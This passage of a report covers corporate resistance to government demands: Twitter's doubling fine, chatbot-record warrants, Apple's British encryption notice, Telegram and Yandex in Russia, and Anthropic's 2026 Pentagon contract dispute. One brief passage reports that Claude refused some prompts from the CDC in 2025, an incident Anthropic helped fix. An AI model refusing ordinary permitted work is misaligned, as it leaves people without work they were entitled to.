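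Under this formula, the total after *n* days is $50,000 × (2^n − 1). It passes $400 million on the 13th day. Yahoo's threatened fine, which doubled weekly, would have taken eight weeks to reach that level. On the 20th day the total is $52 billion, more than Elon Musk had paid for Twitter. After 31 days it is $107 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy.

The appeals court upheld the penalty in July 2023. It said that a doubling fine would generally be improper without a cap on the daily amount, but Twitter had not objected to the formula in Howell's court. A company that objects at once therefore has a good chance of getting a cap.

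The judges also held that the warrant and the gag order were separate, so Howell could enforce the warrant before deciding whether the gag order was lawful. But they allowed an immediate appeal against the gag order, without the contempt finding that *Ryan* usually requires. Twitter could have handed over the data and kept fighting for the right to tell Trump, though prosecutors would already have had the data. In June 2023 the government agreed that Twitter could notify him, and in October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal.

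### Demands for chatbot conversations

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and sometimes their crimes, so investigators have begun to ask AI companies for records of these conversations. These demands have grown quickly, according to OpenAI's figures.

| Period | Account details and other non-content records | Conversations and files | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
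| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026. It is still small compared with those of older companies such as Google, which received thousands of warrants in late 2015. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 cases where officials requested conversations or files, but in only one of the ten emergency requests.

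Anthropic received far fewer demands than OpenAI. Between July and December 2025 it counted two requests for content and provided data both times. It also received 20 requests for other records and provided data for seven. That seven-in-20 rate is lower than OpenAI's, but 20 requests are too few to show that Anthropic resists more. Officials also asked it seven times to preserve data while they sought a court order or other legal authority.

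Google and Microsoft publish company-wide figures, so readers cannot tell how many of their demands concerned the Gemini or Copilot chatbots.

In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on the first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, citing unsealed court papers from Maine. Homeland Security agents were investigating the administrator of a child abuse site. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents asked OpenAI to identify who had typed the prompts and provide that person's other conversations. They started with text and sought an unknown user, whereas a typical email warrant starts with a known account.

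OpenAI had almost certainly received warrants before this one. It had reported 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and had disclosed data in ten of them, but those cases had not attracted public attention.

The companies' national security figures reveal much less. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands for the second half of 2025 and Anthropic reported 0–99 for all of 2024, so either company may have received none. Anthropic's narrower band comes with a longer delay, so any secret demands it received in 2026 cannot appear in its figures before the end of 2027.

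### Demands for the model itself

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a count of government demands for its models or their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's policy on government requests covers only information about users (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, has no category for models. A lab that received a demand for its weights could publish a complete and accurate report on user data without mentioning that demand.

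The public has also learned about government pressure over models from company blog posts and the press, though none of the three cases described here involved a demand for a copy of the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in a blog post that it had suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government barred all foreign nationals from using them (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said in a blog post that it had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request (Bernama, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*, 2026). Officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. That request became known through a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

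For years, the internet security company Cloudflare has stated in its transparency reports that it has never given anyone its encryption keys or installed law enforcement equipment on its network. An AI lab could similarly state that it has never given a government a copy of its model weights. The statement would need careful wording, because labs already supply some models for use on classified systems and let government testers examine their models. If a demand for weights came with a gag order, removing the statement would carry the same legal risk as removing any other canary.

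## Refusal under British and Russian law, 2014 to 2026

For most of 2025 and 2026, Apple fought a British order that it could not legally admit receiving. British law automatically makes both the existence and the contents of this kind of order secret, whereas in the United States a judge usually has to approve a gag order on a warrant.

Apple is an American company and could, at worst, stop offering a service to British customers. The case matters because the same power binds British companies, which cannot leave as easily and have no foreign government to argue for them. VKontakte and Yandex, two of Russia's best-known internet companies, were in a harsher position because the demands came from the state where they had their offices, staff and most of their customers.

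### The technical capability notice

A technical capability notice is a secret British order requiring a company to maintain the ability to give the authorities access. Officials still need a warrant or similar authorisation to read any messages. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a notice can require a company to be able to remove encryption that it has applied, and can require work outside Britain.

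The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* says that removing the encryption must be reasonably practicable and that the duty covers only encryption applied by the company or its contractors. These limits are difficult to apply when a company writes the encryption software but only the customer's device holds the key. Officials can argue that the company applied the encryption, and the company can argue that removing it is impracticable.

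The procedure has six steps.

1. Officials consult the company about cost, feasibility and the design of the capability, usually long before any notice.
2. The Home Secretary decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews that decision. The commissioner asks whether the minister reasoned lawfully and rationally, which is an easier test to pass than whether the judge would have decided the same way.
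4. The company receives the notice. Neither it nor its staff may reveal the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission.
5. If the company objects, it can refer the notice back for review. A Technical Advisory Board examines the technical and financial consequences, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. The Home Secretary then revokes, changes or confirms the notice, and needs the chief commissioner's approval to change or confirm it.
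6. The company can finally take its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

The regulations in *2025 No. 656* allow 180 days for the review, or longer if the company, the minister and a commissioner all agree. The company does not have to obey the disputed part of the notice during that time, whereas Yahoo had to begin surveillance while its appeal was pending. The government must also contribute to the cost of compliance.

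But the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* bars the company, during the review, from changing the affected service in ways that would make it less able to help with warrants. It could not, for example, switch on encryption to which only customers hold the keys. The Home Secretary can also order a company that has helped with warrants before to give advance warning of such changes. These rules are designed to make refusal less effective. When Apple began encrypting phones by default in 2014, the FBI could only complain afterwards, but British officials can find out about a similar plan early enough to serve a notice before the company carries it out.

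### Apple withdraws a feature

On February 7, 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had served a notice on Apple that January. According to the summary of the story in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the government wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users in other countries. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* lists a later court filing that also described worldwide access.

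The target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that Apple had released in 2022. Two weeks after the *Post*'s story, Apple stopped offering it to new users in Britain. Apple said existing British users would have to turn it off themselves and would get time to do so. Apple had still set no deadline by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a digest by the privacy site anoni.net. The setting remained available everywhere else.

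Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggested that Apple had effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That is fair for new British users, whose backups Apple can again read and hand over, but not for the reported demand for foreign users' data. Apple could have met that demand only by building a way into a feature it still sold abroad. The Record reported that when Apple announced the withdrawal, it said it had "never built a backdoor or master key".

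Apple could not tell customers why it was withdrawing the setting, so it could not seek public support as it had in its 2016 open letter. The withdrawal worked like a warrant canary in Britain, and the public could interpret it mainly because the *Post* had already published the leak.

### A hearing without names

When Apple went to the tribunal in early 2025, the Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret. On March 5 it asked the judges to leave the hearing off the public list. They refused, calling a wholly secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step", and published a listing without the parties' names. Eleven media organisations, three civil liberties groups and five members of the US Congress wrote in favour of openness. On April 7 the judges ruled that naming Apple and the subject of the case would not harm national security.

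Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a parallel claim. According to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*, the tribunal planned to hear both cases largely in public on "assumed facts". The lawyers would argue as though the notice existed, without the government admitting that it did. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that the tribunal used this method after the Snowden leaks, deciding the law in public and then applying it to the real facts in private. The public therefore gets a ruling on what the law allows, but not on whether the government followed it.

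### American pressure and a second notice

Apple's strongest support came from its own government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote on February 25, 2025, that forcing Apple to build a backdoor would be an "egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. After meeting the British prime minister, President Trump said, "We told them you can't do this," and compared the demand to what one hears about in China. In July, an official in Britain's technology department told the *Financial Times* that the Home Office would basically have to back down. On August 19, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data.

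The relief did not extend to Apple's British customers. The *Financial Times* reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and quoted two senior British figures as saying that Washington was no longer pressing for withdrawal. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) described the new demand as limited to users in Britain. The American government had defended Americans' data, so it had much less reason to help once the order no longer covered that data.

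The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of what it later called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Apple had asked Britain's permission to discuss the matter in Washington. They wrote that Britain let Apple brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but not Congress. If their account is right, British secrecy law prevented Apple from discussing the matter with its own country's legislators.

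### What the tribunal made public

On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a British court has, against the government's wishes, publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order.

British judges normally accept a minister's view of a national security risk unless it is irrational or breaks some other rule of public law. But in 2025, in a case where MI5 gave false evidence, the High Court held that this deference depends on the court's confidence in how officials prepared their assessment. The Home Secretary's evidence gave the tribunal little reason for confidence. She maintained that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny that the notice existed, although newspapers had cited Home Office sources. She said that an investigation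 had identified no government source, but gave no details of it, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). She also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had done harm.

The judges inferred that the government had itself authorised some of the briefings. They said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). A freedom of information request had failed in February, when Britain's information regulator, the ICO, let the Home Office neither confirm nor deny that it held anything about the notice (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

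The contents remain secret. The September 2026 hearing that led to the ruling had a public part, a private part without the campaigners, and a closed part without Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. In 2008, Yahoo's lawyers could not see the government's secret filings and had no such lawyer to argue in their place.

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. A government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep helping the police as it had for years, and that such decisions should not be made in the boardrooms of technology companies. The description of continued help is accurate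 for iCloud's standard setting, under which Apple holds the encryption keys, but for accounts with Advanced Data Protection, Apple would have to develop a means of access it has never had.

### The same notice served on a British company

The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator covers anyone who provides a telecommunications service to people in Britain, so a British company and Apple can receive the same kind of notice. The code of practice exempts services with fewer than 10,000 users from building an interception or hacking capability. A British service the size of Lavabit, which had 400,000 customers, would be far above that limit.

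A British company has fewer ways to refuse a notice than a foreign one. The Home Secretary can ask a court to enforce any notice against a company in Britain. Against a company abroad, she can do so only if the notice supports interception or the collection of communications records, not hacking into devices. Only operators in Britain can receive a national security notice, a broader order to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security.

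Apple could withdraw one feature in one country and keep offering it elsewhere. A British company could also withdraw a feature in Britain, but a notice can cover its service to foreign customers too, and its managers and engineers would probably be in Britain. If it moved abroad and kept its British customers, it would still be an operator under the Act. It also could not expect an American president to raise its case with the prime minister.

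### Durov leaves VKontakte

Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. In December 2013 the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, demanded personal data on the organisers of VKontakte groups supporting the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. Durov refused, arguing that Russian jurisdiction did not cover Ukrainian users. He published this account on April 16, 2014, with a copy of the demand. He also revealed that prosecutors had told him in March to close a group run by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

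Five days later, Durov lost his job as chief executive. He told the technology site TechCrunch that he had left Russia and had no plans to return.

Durov's refusal may not have been the only reason he lost his job. VKontakte's shareholders had been fighting over the company since the investment fund UCP bought 48% of it in 2013, and Durov had already sold his 12% stake. The company said it was only acting on a resignation letter he had submitted in March and had not properly withdrawn. As with Qwest, the claim of retaliation depends heavily on timing and on the word of an aggrieved executive. But Durov had better evidence than Qwest's Joseph Nacchio, because he could show the public what the FSB had asked for.

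His departure did little to help VKontakte's users. The internet group Mail.ru took full ownership in September 2014, and most users stayed. Russian police later brought criminal cases over posts and shared images on the site, and by August 2018 there were so many that Mail.ru itself called for an amnesty. Durov's exile was less complete than he had suggested. In 2024 the investigative outlet Important Stories reported leaked border records showing that he had returned to Russia dozens of times between 2015 and 2021.

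### Telegram's keys

Durov had launched the messaging app Telegram with his brother Nikolai in 2013. By the time Russia demanded its encryption keys in 2017, Telegram's company was registered in London and its development team was in Dubai. Russia was therefore not Telegram's home state, although Durov was born there and it was a large market for the app.

A 2016 Russian law, usually called the Yarovaya law, required messaging services to give the FSB the information needed to decode users' messages. On July 12, 2017, the FSB demanded this information from Telegram for six telephone numbers, saying their users were suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone.

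That was true for only some of Telegram's messages. In a "secret chat", only the two users' devices hold the keys, so Telegram would have had to alter its app to read anything. The company stores ordinary chats on its own servers and controls the keys, which it says it splits between several countries. For those chats, Telegram was in the same position as Yahoo with its customers' emails, and users were protected because the Russian police could not easily reach Telegram's servers.

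In October 2017 a Moscow court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, about $14,000, which was less than 6% of the first day of the fine Yahoo had been threatened with. Losing the Russian market was the greater penalty. In March 2018 Russia's Supreme Court rejected Telegram's challenge to the FSB's procedure for demanding encryption keys. On April 13, another Moscow court ordered internet providers to block the app after an 18-minute hearing. Telegram's lawyers stayed away at Durov's request, because he did not want to lend the hearing legitimacy.

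### The block of 2018 to 2020

Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, tried to block Telegram by ordering internet providers to drop traffic to the IP addresses of Telegram's servers. Telegram moved its traffic to addresses it rented from Amazon and Google. When Roskomnadzor blocked one address, Telegram switched to another and sent the new address to users' apps through push notifications.

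Roskomnadzor then began blocking whole ranges of IP addresses. A typical range contains 65,536 addresses, and Telegram might have been using only a few of them. Within days the regulator had blocked more than 18 million addresses, but most Telegram users could still connect. The blocks cut off Russian shops, online games and other businesses that used the same cloud companies.

Evasion also depended on other companies. Durov said that Apple had stopped Telegram from updating its app anywhere in the world after Russia asked Apple to remove it from the App Store. Apple allowed updates again at the start of June 2018.

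Russian officials kept using Telegram during the block, and the government published coronavirus information on it. Roskomnadzor lifted the block on June 18, 2020, citing Durov's willingness to act against terrorism and extremism on the service. Telegram did not say that it had given up any keys.

Durov said Telegram had 30 million Russian users that month, about twice as many as when the block began. Its worldwide audience had also doubled in that time, from 200 million to 400 million. The block therefore does not seem to have driven Russians away or won Telegram many users who admired its refusal.

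Telegram's success depended on the limits of Russia's filtering equipment in 2018. A 2019 law required internet providers to install equipment that identifies an app by its traffic patterns and can slow or block it regardless of which addresses it uses. In August 2025 Russia restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp while promoting Max, a state-backed messenger, and in February 2026 it began slowing all of Telegram.

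### Yandex's quiet agreement

Yandex, Russia's largest search company, could not have followed Telegram's example. Its parent company was registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq in New York, but Yandex's headquarters, thousands of its staff and most of its revenue were in Russia.

In June 2019 the Russian news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had demanded encryption keys for Yandex's email and file storage services several months earlier. The law allowed ten days to comply, and Yandex had not done so. The FSB reportedly wanted session keys, the temporary secrets that protect each connection. These keys can expose passwords, and a Yandex password opened many of the company's other services. Yandex said publicly that the law did not require it to hand over keys to all its users' traffic, and that it could comply with the law without violating their privacy.

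Within days, the head of Roskomnadzor announced that Yandex and the FSB had found a solution. Neither side disclosed the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Yandex persuaded the FSB to accept data on named accounts, which would have been a substantial success, or gave up the keys in some form.

Yandex published its first transparency report in October 2020. It received more than 15,000 government requests in the first half of that year and refused about 16% of them. These figures count requests for users' data, so they do not show whether the FSB could access the data by other means.

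### Podchasov v. Russia

Telegram never won a ruling against the FSB's 2017 demand, but one of its users did. Anton Podchasov and 34 others challenged the demand in Russian courts and lost. He then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in *Podchasov v. Russia* on February 13, 2024.

The court found that Russia had violated the right to private life because of three features of its law. The law made services store everyone's messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for a year. It let the security services reach stored data directly, without showing the company a court's authorisation. It also required companies to be able to decrypt messages even when only the users held the keys. The judges accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but found the decryption requirement disproportionate in a democratic society because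 a company could not open messages encrypted this way for six suspects without weakening encryption for all its users.

The ruling had no practical effect in Russia, which took no part in the proceedings and had passed a law against carrying out such judgments. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. The court could still hear the case only because the events took place before September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

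The Strasbourg ruling may matter more in Britain, which is still bound by the Convention and whose courts must take Strasbourg's rulings into account. Apple can cite the ruling's reasoning on encryption, which does not depend on how badly Russia supervised its security service. The government can answer that Britain requires a judge's approval for a notice and a separate authorisation for each use, and that a notice limited to British users does not affect anyone else's encryption. The last argument is weaker if Apple would have to write software that could open accounts anywhere. The notice might show whether it would, but its contents are secret.

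### Withdrawal, exile, evasion and settlement

The four responses had very different costs.

| Response | Legal exposure | Political backlash | Customer trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: Apple in Britain | Two tribunal claims, no known fine | Criticism from the British government, support from Washington | New British users cannot get the feature; foreign users kept it |
| Exile: Durov and VKontakte | No known penalty for the refusal | Durov lost his position, possibly for other reasons too | Most users stayed, under new owners |
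| Evasion: Telegram | A small fine, then a two-year block | A long campaign by the regulator | Russian use doubled, in line with growth elsewhere |
| Quiet settlement: Yandex | No known penalty | Brief, and over within days of the news | Customers cannot tell what it conceded |

Yandex appears to have suffered least, but its customers have the least evidence that it protected them. By withdrawing, Apple was more honest with its customers, who at least knew that they had lost something. Durov lost the most personally, at VKontakte, and left the users' data with people who had not refused. Only Telegram kept its Russian service running without being known to have surrendered keys, which it could do because its servers, staff and registered company were already outside Russia.

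Open courts explain part of the difference from Apple's experience in 2016. The order against Apple that year was public, so the company could rally support before any higher court ruled. Britain's secrecy duty prevented it from doing the same there. But openness alone did not protect Telegram, whose blocking order came from a court that reporters could attend. The British tribunal met partly in secret and still ruled against the government twice, because its judges were willing to test what ministers told them. American companies do not always get an open court, and Yahoo's 2008 challenge was more secret than Apple's in London.

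## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the penalties that followed, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic refused a contract term, which it was legally free to do, whereas Yahoo, Apple and Telegram had refused orders. The Pentagon already used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, on classified networks and wanted to continue under an "all lawful uses" term that removed Anthropic's restrictions. The Pentagon did not ask for the model's weights or customer data. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

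Qwest could not prove retaliation, but Anthropic could cite social media posts in which the president and the secretary of war said they were punishing the company for its refusal.

### A cleared supplier

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

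Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the two disputed uses throughout this period. The Pentagon's version of the policy was otherwise looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude, so the restrictions were only contractual promises.

### Three months of emails

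In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff. Officials told Anthropic it would first have to drop every restriction. From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued about this by email and exchanged draft clauses.

Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to surveillance because, in his view, the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have prevented the surveillance Anthropic feared.

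The Pentagon answered that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, CBS News reported. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the military. But accepting them would have let a supplier set limits beyond the law, and officials objected to that in principle.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in a memorandum that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The order presumably left Michael little room to compromise. Michael told Amodei that the restrictions were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to emails described by The Next Web (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

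Amodei replied on January 15 that his proposals reflected how the models behaved and did not second-guess how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for a hard line against abuses of AI in democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

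### A deadline and two threats

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and later described the meeting in a court declaration, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that it was insecure. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

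He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) called the threats of exclusion and compulsion "inherently contradictory", because the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated its product as indispensable. The two justifications did contradict each other, but the threats made sense as bargaining, since exclusion would hurt Anthropic's business and compulsion might get the Pentagon what it wanted anyway. Meanwhile, Michael was calling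 Amodei a liar with a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

### The directives and the designation

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. He had also called for a boycott of Apple in 2016, when he had no power to impose one on the government.

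A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud provider with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic even for civilian work.

Michael then signed a four-page justification on March 2, and Hegseth formally issued the designation on March 3. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* that Anthropic received notice on March 4 that the designation took effect immediately. Hegseth relied on a law that Congress passed to keep hostile actors from sabotaging military computer systems. The law let him exclude Anthropic from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for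 intelligence, command or weapons. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the designation applied to their use of Claude only when it was a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that Michael was treating Anthropic as a difficult supplier he could still do business with. He may instead have believed that better terms would remove the danger, but the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the contract's terms.

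They did not reach a deal. That day the press published an internal message Amodei had written on February 27. In it, he called the safeguards in a new agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon "safety theater" and wrote that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". Amodei apologised for the tone on March 5. Four days later Anthropic sued in California and Washington. A California judge blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them again in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion from military contracts on September 25, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

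### The Pentagon's reasons

Officials had more serious arguments than their posts suggested. One came from a meeting on December 4, when Michael asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer outraged Michael. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines, which he described as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

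The two sides disagree about what Anthropic said. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, Michael insisted that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans. He also complained that the Anthropic witness who contradicted him had not been in the room. An offer to consider exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer facing an incoming missile could not wait for a company to respond, so the Pentagon had good reason to want exceptions agreed in advance.

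Another reason was that Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor whose software used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the American capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. Michael took it as a sign that the company might cut off access, and he recalled worrying that "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". He said Pentagon leaders then realised that they had no alternative supplier (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

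In justifying the designation, Michael cited Anthropic's questioning of a military operation as evidence of hostility. But the court record does not show whether the executive who asked objected on moral grounds or only doubted that Claude could do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February directives that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

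The worry about dependence was better founded. At the time, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a defence official said that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. The government's lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could be far more serious.

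These are good reasons to hire a second supplier or end the contract, but they do not explain banning Claude at the housing finance agency or threatening contractors' civilian business. Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but Lin found that the company could not do this once a model was deployed. Michael also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons, a complaint about public statements that later caused the government trouble in court.

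### Lost business and frightened customers

Anthropic's penalty was the loss of government business rather than a fine, and agencies began cutting it off within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days, the Treasury stopped using Claude, Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. The trade publication MeriTalk counted eight agencies besides the Pentagon whose final termination orders Judge Lin ruled unlawful in August. At others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, the record did not establish that a final decision had been made.

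The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, so losing it cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about 1% of its annual sales at the rate of late 2025. Hegseth's threat against contractors was far more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's business customers also sold to the military or worked with companies that did.

More than 100 of these customers contacted Anthropic, some unsure whether they could keep using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The managing partner of J2 Ventures, an investor in defence start-ups, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

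In its complaint, Anthropic said that the government's actions could jeopardise "hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The company later told the court that, if the full ban survived, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

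That forecast deserves some caution, because Anthropic made it while asking a judge for relief and the figure depended on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. It was also never fully tested, because Lin's injunction of March 26 limited the immediate effects and the Pentagon retreated from Hegseth's original wording, which let contractors use Claude for civilian clients. The inquiries and lost contracts are better evidence of harm than the multibillion-dollar forecast.

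Contractors bore costs whether or not they had a view on the dispute. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and companies having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explained that even reporting every use was difficult, because a company may not know that an application it bought uses a second supplier's software that sends requests to Claude.

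### New users and support from rivals' staff

Consumers reacted differently from contractors. Anthropic reported "unprecedented demand" for Claude in the days after Hegseth's announcement, and the app reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to the website Circlo. Another site, Parameter, reported that more people were deleting ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. This is behavioural evidence of customer trust, which Apple's refusal in 2016 never clearly produced. But an App Store ranking compares downloads over a short period, and many people who download a free app never pay for it.

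On March 4 Anthropic disclosed that its annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $19 billion. Cryptopolitan's *Anthropic shakes off Pentagon beef as annual revenue surges* (2026) reported that the rate had been $9 billion late in 2025. The ban was only five days old, so it can explain little of the increase, which Anthropic attributed to heavier use of its products, including its programming tool Claude Code. At the new rate, the company could afford to lose the Pentagon's own contract, and losing even $2 billion to the wider ban would have cost it about a tenth of its annual sales.

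Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a joint letter to the court supporting Anthropic. They agreed that current AI could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and that the government should not use it for domestic mass surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the same two issues, which she wrote "deserved more deliberation than they got".

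Apple's competitors had also supported it in 2016, but none of them could have given the FBI an unlocked iPhone, whereas the Pentagon could replace Claude with a rival's model. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, but on the day of Trump's order it had also agreed to supply the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the agreement's main clauses. The first lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. Later clauses narrow this permission. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

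| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
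| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only use and security-cleared staff |

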